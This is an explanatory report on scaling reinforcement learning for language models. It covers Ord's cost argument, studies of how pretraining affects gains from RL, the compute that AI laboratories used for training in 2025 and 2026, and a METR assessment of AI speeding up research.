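The information argument also has a mathematical problem as an explanation of Ord's charts. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same learning, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic scale but keep the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training continued. Ord accepted this objection in the online discussion and suggested that longer rollouts could be part of the explanation. The average answer from DeepSeek's R1 grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training.

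If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many updates. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, each tenfold increase in compute then improves performance by half as much as it would if rollout length stayed constant. Developers might recover some of the loss by limiting rollout length, but in ScaleRL's results, longer rollouts gave the model a higher performance ceiling.

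Agents make this trade-off harder. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025) that one attempt in RL typically used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and that people hoped to use 1 million to 100 million next. He was slightly pessimistic about training on such long tasks from a single final reward. He suspected that OpenAI had trained deep research on shorter pieces of the work and relied on the model to combine them. But researchers had once expected mathematics and code to need rewards for each step of reasoning, and simpler methods worked better. MiniMax has since reported RL with a context of 1 million tokens for M4, so developers have at least reached the lower end of the range Lambert described.

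### Whether longer reasoning stays expensive

Ord is also concerned about the cost of inference, because a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. In his comparison of two Claude models, the one trained to reason did only slightly better at the same length, and most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens to reason. Ord assumed that the two shared a base model, which Anthropic had not confirmed.

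Many consumers pay roughly $1 a day for AI. Ord estimates that few would pay more than $10, so a company could not simply offer them 1,000 times as much computation per question.

Epoch AI agrees that the first version of a new ability may be expensive, but expects its price to fall quickly. A developer can run a strong model for a long time, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train a smaller model on them. This process, called distillation, turns inference computation into training data. Costs can also fall as models learn to reason more briefly and as chips and software improve. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost.

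Epoch AI estimated that costs fall overall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, something that costs 1,000 times too much today would become affordable in three to four and a half years. Later in 2026, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold annual fall, which would shorten the wait to about two years and eight months. These rates may be too optimistic for agents, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in unfamiliar situations, and very small models may never be good agents.

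### Ord's forecast and the progress of 2026

Ord wrote in the online discussion that he expected AI progress to slow, although this was not his main claim. Progress had not slowed by December 2026, when METR's time horizon was doubling about twice as fast as in the original 2025 estimate.

AI progress also sped up as RL grew, before Ord made his forecast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies began to focus on RL. The timing suggests that RL contributed, but it isn't enough to distinguish the effect of RL from that of the longer reasoning that came with it.

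Ord's narrower claim about RL is harder to judge. He had allowed for one or two more jumps from RL, and the models of 2026 may reflect those jumps, but they also benefited from other changes. MiniMax M4, for example, combined more RL with a much larger model. SemiAnalysis still described RL scaling as "enormously expensive" in 2026, which fits Ord's view that the cheap gains would end.

A better test would add RL to one base model and compare the results at the same number of tokens. Cursor did the first part with Composer 1.5. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor increased RL 20-fold on the same pretrained base and used more compute for RL than pretraining the base had taken. By Ord's rule, that increase should improve results about as much as using 4.5 times as many tokens at inference. If Composer 1.5 gained much more than that at a fixed number of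 tokens, Ord's estimate would be too pessimistic.

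## Does a better base model make reinforcement learning pay more?

In small controlled experiments, a better base model usually ends up with a higher score after the same amount of reinforcement learning (RL). In chess, models with more pretraining also improved faster under RL. In mathematics, better base models also tended to reach higher scores, but results on how fast they improved were mixed. None of these experiments involved long agent tasks.

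### Why RL needs early successes

RL can reinforce a success only if the model produces one. If a model solves a task with probability q and makes 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁶

This probability is about 1.6% when q is 0.1%, and 56% when q is 5%. If each training step covers 48 tasks, a model with q at 0.1% would succeed on fewer than one task per step on average, while a model with q at 5% would succeed on about 27. Since GRPO gets no learning signal from a task when every attempt fails, the weaker model needs about 35 times as many rollouts for each group that provides one. This takes a lot of compute when each rollout is a long agent run.

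Supervised training can provide the first successes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this on problems that chain four operations on a string of letters, such as rotating it and then changing its case. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy after 80 million tokens. A supervised warm-up on such chains brought accuracy to 40% on one set of problems and 48% on another, and RL then raised it to about 50% and 61% with half the token budget.

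Partial credit can also help. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned a puzzle game about sorting robots into programming tasks with a newly invented syntax. Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The team then rewarded the model for each test case its programs passed. This produced almost no complete solutions but brought the model closer to them. After the team switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply. The final model could solve the whole test set.

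### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, pretraining sets the limit on what an agent can learn. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

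A made-up example shows how RL can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem but lower its score with many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It solves about five of them with one attempt each and nearly all of them with 128. After RL, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so it scores 60% with either one attempt or 128. Most users would prefer the model after RL, because it succeeds far more often on the first try.

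A model can also guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 hard problems it had answered correctly from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. The pattern was the same in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The team also found that the base model gave a high probability to solutions written by the RL model, but they checked only two problems.

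*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives similar evidence for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After RL, the model solved 29 school mathematics problems that the base model had got wrong with its most likely answer, but the base model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In another experiment, 2,000 more steps of RL after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to about 41%, so longer training did improve reasoning somewhat.

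There is also evidence that RL can add abilities. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which they say extended a model's abilities on two-dimensional letter puzzles that its base model did poorly on. Their own robot puzzles are a clearer case, because with RL the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving the whole test set. In related experiments, skills learned through RL carried over to harder versions of a task and to new combinations, but much less to problems that needed an unfamiliar approach.

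Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that task difficulty explains much of this disagreement. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems in this range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points on problems harder than those in pretraining. RL on problems far beyond the model's abilities did not bring such gains.

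The same team varied how often pretraining included problems with a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When this setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model did not learn to solve problems in it through RL. A share of 1% was enough, even though those examples took only two operations and the hardest test problems took 20. Adding a mid-training stage also beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, for the same training budget.

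It is less clear whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chained problems had no effect unless fine-tuning had included some two-part examples, even though the model could already solve each part separately. This conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which RL did teach models to combine skills they already had. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with new structures. Tasks that require a new skill seem harder. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising basic skills improved performance on such tasks only slightly, while training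 on the tasks directly improved it much more.

For agents, sharpening an existing ability can have the same practical effect as adding a new one. Suppose RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 99%. On a task with 20 independent steps, the chance of success rises from about one in a million to 82%. The base model could in principle do the task, but it would need about a million attempts per success, which is impractical. Yue and colleagues mostly tested single answers, and they suggest that the lack of repeated interaction with an environment may be one reason RL added so little.

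### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the return on RL changes with the amount of pretraining. They used chess because records of human games are plentiful, a program can check every move, and even small models can learn to play. Their training had three stages:

1. Pretraining on human games. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and saw about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.
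2. Supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles. Each example listed several possible continuations and then gave the best one.
3. RL with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles. The model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

The team ran RL on 36 pretrained models, in four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. It counted 10N operations for each token of a rollout: 2N to generate it, 2N to process it with a reference copy of the model, and 6N for the update. Pretraining takes 6N per token.

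The results fitted this formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

- R is the success rate with one attempt at puzzles of intermediate difficulty, after C FLOPs of RL.
- L is the pretraining loss, and f(L) is the success rate after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of pretraining tokens.
- g(N, D) is the slope, or how much each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the success rate.

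The formula describes the nearly straight middle part of the ScaleRL curve. The fit for f(L) is about 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L), so lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises the predicted success rate from 24% to 30%. Models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher success rates after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of RL and −0.99 at 10²⁰. Weakly pretrained models therefore did not catch up when every model received the same amount of RL.

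The slope was harder to predict, but it also rose with pretraining. Its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84. In the team's fits, each of which left out one model size, ten times as many tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while ten times as many parameters raised it by only 0.4 to 1.4 points.

If a better base model starts RL with a higher score and also gains more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, its lead grows as RL is scaled up. Suppose model A solves 15% of puzzles after 10¹⁸ FLOPs of RL and gains 4 points from each tenfold increase. Model B is the same size but was pretrained on ten times as much data. It solves 25% after the same amount of RL and gains 5.7 points from each tenfold increase, 1.7 more than A. With 100 times as much RL compute, A reaches 23% and B reaches 36.4%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 13.4. A would need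 about 300 times its original RL compute to reach B's initial 25%. These numbers are invented, except for the 1.7-point difference.

Better pretraining also seemed to raise the ceiling, though the team could estimate it only for the 20-million-parameter models because the other runs were too short. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were generally higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

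Loss predicted later scores much better for the chess models than a closely related measure did in Singhal and colleagues' mid-training experiments. One likely reason is that all the chess models learned from the same kind of games, so lower loss nearly always meant better chess. An agent's base model learns from many kinds of text, so its average loss may fall because it has become better at predicting text that has little to do with the agent's tasks.

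### How to divide compute between pretraining and RL

Shen and colleagues compared runs that divided the same total compute differently between pretraining and RL, and looked for the best division at each budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, continuing to pretrain gave better results than starting RL early on a weak model, but further pretraining brought smaller gains as the budget grew, and additional compute became more useful for RL.

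In the fitted formula, RL's best share also rises with model size, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The exact percentages matter less than the trend, because the predicted success rate barely changes when the split is slightly off.

The results were different for pass@16, which rose quickly at first for the smallest model but stayed nearly flat during RL for the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. Using compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount for RL. A developer whose users can test many attempts and keep the best might therefore want to put more compute into pretraining than one whose users need the first attempt to work.

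To see why the two measures differed, the team looked at how RL changed the probability of individual moves in a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. In other hard puzzles, the correct move stayed outside the top three while RL strengthened a wrong move that was already ranked first. Such changes can raise pass@1 on some puzzles while making others harder to solve even with many attempts.

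The correct moves that RL made more likely were rare beforehand, but the model could already produce some of them. A move with a probability of 5% appears at least once in 56% of groups of 16 attempts, and in 34% of groups of eight, the size Shen and colleagues used for RL. The result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that base models can often produce the solutions RL favours. It shows that RL can turn a very unlikely choice into the usual one, but not that RL can find a choice the model would never make.

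RL also led the models to consider more and better moves. It did less to deepen their search, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. This is a concern for agents, which may need to plan much further ahead.

### The evidence from mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical text, and saved 14 versions along the way. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. As in chess, the versions with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

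Model versions saved partway through a training run can be misleadingly weak. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared a model saved 40 billion tokens into a longer run with one that had completed a 40-billion-token run. After fine-tuning, the unfinished model solved 9.4% of a set of easy problems within 16 attempts, while the finished one solved 18.0%. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by training each saved version on 5 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate, as at the end of a normal run.

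Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested much larger models. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The share of test problems a model got wrong fell as a power of RL compute C:

error rate ∝ C^(−k), where k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

K is the upper limit of k, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half of K. In one fit for the base models, K was 0.135 and N₀ was 13.1 billion parameters. With these values, ten times as much RL compute cuts errors by about 10% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 20% for one with 32 billion and 23% for one with 72 billion. Larger models therefore learned faster, but the advantage of size levelled off above 32 billion. At first, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one for the same compute, because its smaller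 size allowed more training steps.

Factors other than model size also mattered. The same type of formula fitted Llama 3 models, but with a lower K. By these fits, ten times as much RL cuts errors by about 16% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 21% for the 72-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model. The two are almost the same size, so their earlier training may explain much of the difference, although the experiment did not isolate its effect.

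Qi and colleagues' results are less favourable to more pretraining. They trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters on educational web pages, then mid-trained them mostly on mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem. All five models in the table had the same mid-training and the same amounts of fine-tuning and RL.

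| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Before RL | After RL | Gain from RL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 |

The best base model also scored highest after RL, but RL added roughly the same number of points to all five models. The larger model did worse than the smaller one at 80 billion tokens but much better at 160 billion. Across the wider set of tests, the 1-billion-parameter model gained little from pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens, and some scores outside mathematics fell after 160 billion.

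Mid-training on mathematical text made RL more useful, and the gain from RL tended to grow as the team added more of that text. Without any, the model sometimes scored worse after RL than after fine-tuning alone on measures that used 16 attempts.

More pretraining increased the gain from RL in Shen and colleagues' experiments but not clearly in Qi and colleagues', and the type of text may explain the difference. Shen and colleagues' extra pretraining was all on chess in the chess experiments and mostly on mathematics in the 1-billion-parameter check. Qi and colleagues added general web pages and then tested mathematics. For a coding agent, more code and more records of agent work might therefore help RL more than the same number of tokens of ordinary web text. Shen and colleagues offer another explanation for the levelling off, which is that each extra token lowers pretraining loss by less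 than the one before, so it should also add less to the score after RL.

### From chess puzzles to agents

A leading lab cannot use the joint law to decide how to divide its budget. The largest pretraining run in the study used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 1/16,000 of the compute used for the larger Olmo 3 model. The formula also treats gains from RL as linear and unlimited, so with enough compute it would predict success rates above 100%.

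Even within the chess experiments, the formula was less accurate for the largest model. When Shen and colleagues fitted it without one of the three smaller model sizes, its predictions for that size were typically off by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. When they left out the largest size, with 680 million parameters, the error was 4.8 points.

Chess is also much simpler than most agent work. The models needed only 81 tokens and no knowledge of the wider world, and every puzzle had one correct solution that a program could check. The test puzzles took at most 12 moves to solve, while an agent may take hundreds of actions. Tan and colleagues worked at a much larger scale but trained only on mathematics problems with short answers, and their models improved little on code or science questions.

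The closest evidence from agents is an experiment by Raoof and colleagues, in which RL greatly improved a small model only after fine-tuning on records of a stronger agent. This fits the first-success calculation, but the better start came from fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much a coding agent would gain if the same compute went into more pretraining.

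## Where did the laboratories put their training compute in 2025 and 2026?

OpenAI improved its models mainly through reinforcement learning in 2025, then carried out its largest training run so far for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Anthropic reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, which is less than outsiders estimate for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Final training runs account for only a minority of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. The companies publish few such figures, so most numbers for individual models are outside estimates.

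### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, and called it "the next step in scaling the unsupervised learning paradigm", meaning pretraining. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, and estimates GPT-4's compute in several ways. GPT-4 reportedly used 280 billion parameters per token and learned from 13 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. It also reportedly took 25,000 A100 chips three months at a third of their top speed, which gives about 2.0 × 10²⁵. The essay uses a slightly higher figure, 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would put GPT-4.5 at 2.5 × 10²⁶.

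Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. OpenAI's launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

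The disappointment with GPT-4.5 does not show that pretraining had stopped working. The essay compares the model with eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released over eight months in 2024. Meta's methods probably changed little over those months, so the differences between the models came mostly from pretraining compute. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were on or above the Llama 3 trend. It had improved on GPT-4 about as much as would be expected from ten times the compute, but by then people were comparing it with much cheaper models that had gained from better post-training. However, GPT-4.5 also benefited from two more years of post-training research than GPT-4, and that effect cannot be separated from the effect of pretraining without access to the base models.

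### The models built on GPT-4o

Meanwhile, OpenAI was getting much larger gains from an older base model. According to outside reporting by Kourabi and Patel, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the base model of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. They conclude that post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's main models.

Analysts disagree about when the shared base ended. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 was the newest model in the series. Others suspect that GPT-5.2 already had a new base, because its knowledge extended to August 2025, while GPT-5.1's ended in September 2024. Mid-training on recent text could also explain the newer knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, dates the change slightly later. He concludes from the pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026 that its pretraining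 hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

If OpenAI had kept increasing training compute a hundredfold with each GPT generation, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOPs. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, so he thought the run would have been "pretty irresponsible".

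GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes to better returns from post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. A shortage of chips explains why GPT-5 was not 100 times larger than GPT-4, but it does not explain why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already trained.

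Epoch AI gives an example in which a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training produces an equally good model after only $20 million of pretraining, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The dollar amounts are even rougher, since Epoch AI also suggests that GPT-4.5 may have cost only slightly less than Grok 4, at around $500 million.

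OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI gives two reasons why it probably chose a smaller model:

- Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, and every trial costs more on a larger model because the model has to run in its training environments.
- OpenAI had little time. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

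The comparison covers only the final training run. If we include experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Epoch AI's forecast

In the same September 2025 article, Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI would go back to larger training runs. It expected GPT-6 to take far more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. One reason, which Ord also gives for RL, was that expanding post-training adds little to total compute only while post-training is a small part of the total. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, so a developer that started with it at 1% of pretraining compute would be using equal amounts for both after eight months. Another reason was that OpenAI was about to receive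 many more chips.

GPT-5.5 came first, in 2026. Outside observers widely believe it is a new, larger pretrained model, partly because OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4, and its knowledge cutoff was later. This evidence is indirect, since a company can raise a price for other reasons.

OpenAI has been more open about GPT-6 Astra, which it announced on September 3, 2026. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* quotes the company as attributing the model's gains to "advances across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI lists the same three on its launch page but does not say how much each contributed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described Astra's training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate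 site in Texas.

If "largest" refers to compute, Epoch AI's forecast was correct. The number of chips makes this plausible. Transformer reports that an H100, a common AI chip in 2025, is about three times as fast as the A100s that trained GPT-4. If Astra's chips were only as fast as H100s, 100,000 of them running for three months would provide about 12 times the compute used to train GPT-4, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4.5. Faster chips or a longer run would provide more. But OpenAI has not published a FLOP count or the length of the run, so it is unclear how much more compute Astra used than GPT-4.5, or how much of it went to RL.

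Even a FLOP count for Astra may not include the compute used by other models, which OpenAI said had a significant role in supervising its training. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that it is similarly debatable whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training text.

### How much other developers spend on RL

Google and Alibaba took a different path from OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel estimate that, at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro had received less than 5% as much compute in post-training as in pretraining. They think Google increased post-training compute for Gemini 3 but still used little compared with other leading labs. Google nevertheless kept up with those labs, and Kourabi and Patel attribute much of its progress to larger-scale pretraining. They estimate that Alibaba's Qwen team also used only about 5% as much compute for post-training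 as for pretraining.

These shares are much lower than those of xAI and Cursor, two companies that scaled RL heavily:

| Model | Post-training compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most language models until September 2024 | About 1% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, at launch | Under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models, around the end of 2025 | About 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
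| Olmo 3, larger model | About 19%, measured in days of work | Published by its developers |
| Grok 4 | About 100%, RL only | Ord's reading of a chart from xAI |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100%, RL only | Digital Applied's account of Cursor's training |

The figures are not fully comparable. Cursor applied RL to an already pretrained model, so RL's share of its compute would be high even if its total compute was modest. The Olmo 3 figure compares time, although the number of chips varied. But measurement alone cannot explain differences this large. Developers with competitive models in 2025 split their compute between pretraining and RL very differently.

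### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI that companies use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down. He also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and many took considerably less.

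Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote on X that this included models that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He also confirmed that the figure includes RL and other post-training, as LessWrong user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). If it didn't, the figure could also mean that Anthropic had kept its pretraining runs small and moved most of its compute into RL.

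"Most" allows for exceptions, which Anthropic did not name. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of AI models, suggested that the Mythos and Fable models were above 10²⁶ FLOPs, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. He thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below that level and Opus 5 might be as well. Before the disclosure, Ryan Greenblatt had speculated, based on Anthropic's total supply of compute, that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOPs (quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). If both are right, Anthropic's strongest models came from much larger runs than most of its others.

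Such guesses can be far off, as Nesov's own revision shows. He had assumed that the Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters for each token and had 120 training tokens for each of those parameters. The usual formula then gives

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOPs

After the disclosure, he suggested about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

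The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one. He had based the old estimate on Anthropic's prices and profit margins, which would also fit a smaller model if Anthropic ran its chips less efficiently.

### Whether progress needs ever larger runs

Anthropic's figures are strong evidence that not every advance requires a larger training run than the one before. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, it took at least two and a half times as much compute to train as most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records more than a year later.

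Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he thinks have contributed more to recent progress than larger runs have. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOPs, as AI makes research more productive.

Pretraining has not necessarily become less important, since better pretraining algorithms let a company improve its base models without using more FLOPs. More efficient methods also make a large run more valuable. Nesov estimates that techniques that became available in 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient. If an earlier model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, Anthropic could now match it with 10²⁶, or use the original 3 × 10²⁶ to train a model that would previously have taken 9 × 10²⁶.

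Anthropic still appears to want larger runs. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment in the meantime. Nesov expects that run to begin in January 2027 and guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. This would fit Josh You's 2025 forecast that no new pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOPs before 2027. If Greenblatt's guess about Mythos is correct, however, Anthropic reached that level earlier.

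Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation from a larger Mythos model. If so, its own training could have used little compute only because Anthropic had already trained the larger model. The published figure would be accurate for Opus 4.8 but would understate the compute needed to create a model like it for the first time.

The disclosure also has legal consequences, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, and some of the most capable models may fall below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers.

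### Final runs and the rest of the research budget

A company can use more compute every year without making any single training run larger. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on R&D compute.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
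|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining money paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reported their total R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. OpenAI's total is an estimate based on figures from The Information, and its share comes from earlier work by Epoch AI. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs themselves, using

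cost = FLOPs / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

- Peak speed is the number of FLOPs a chip could do per second at best. For the H800 chip it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴.
- Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice. They assume 15% to 35% for pretraining.
- The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours, and they assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs at 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, the formula gives about 112 million GPU-hours, or $225 million. RL costs more for the same number of FLOPs because generating rollouts uses the chips inefficiently. At 5% utilization, the same run would cost $1.1 billion. A model's FLOP count can therefore understate how much of a company's computing capacity went into RL.

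The percentages in the table are also uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and its cost could have been between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes video research. Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOPs because experiments often leave chips idle between runs or after a failure, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

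Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy methods others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu draw no conclusion because they have figures for only three companies, with wide margins of error. The OpenAI figure is from 2024, before most of the growth in RL, so the company's share may have changed since.

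Total spending has kept rising quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. At the price calculated above, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost about 2% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter, though much of the spending goes to serving customers.

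### Whether compute for experiments drives progress

If better algorithms let Anthropic keep its training runs small, AI may have helped find them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

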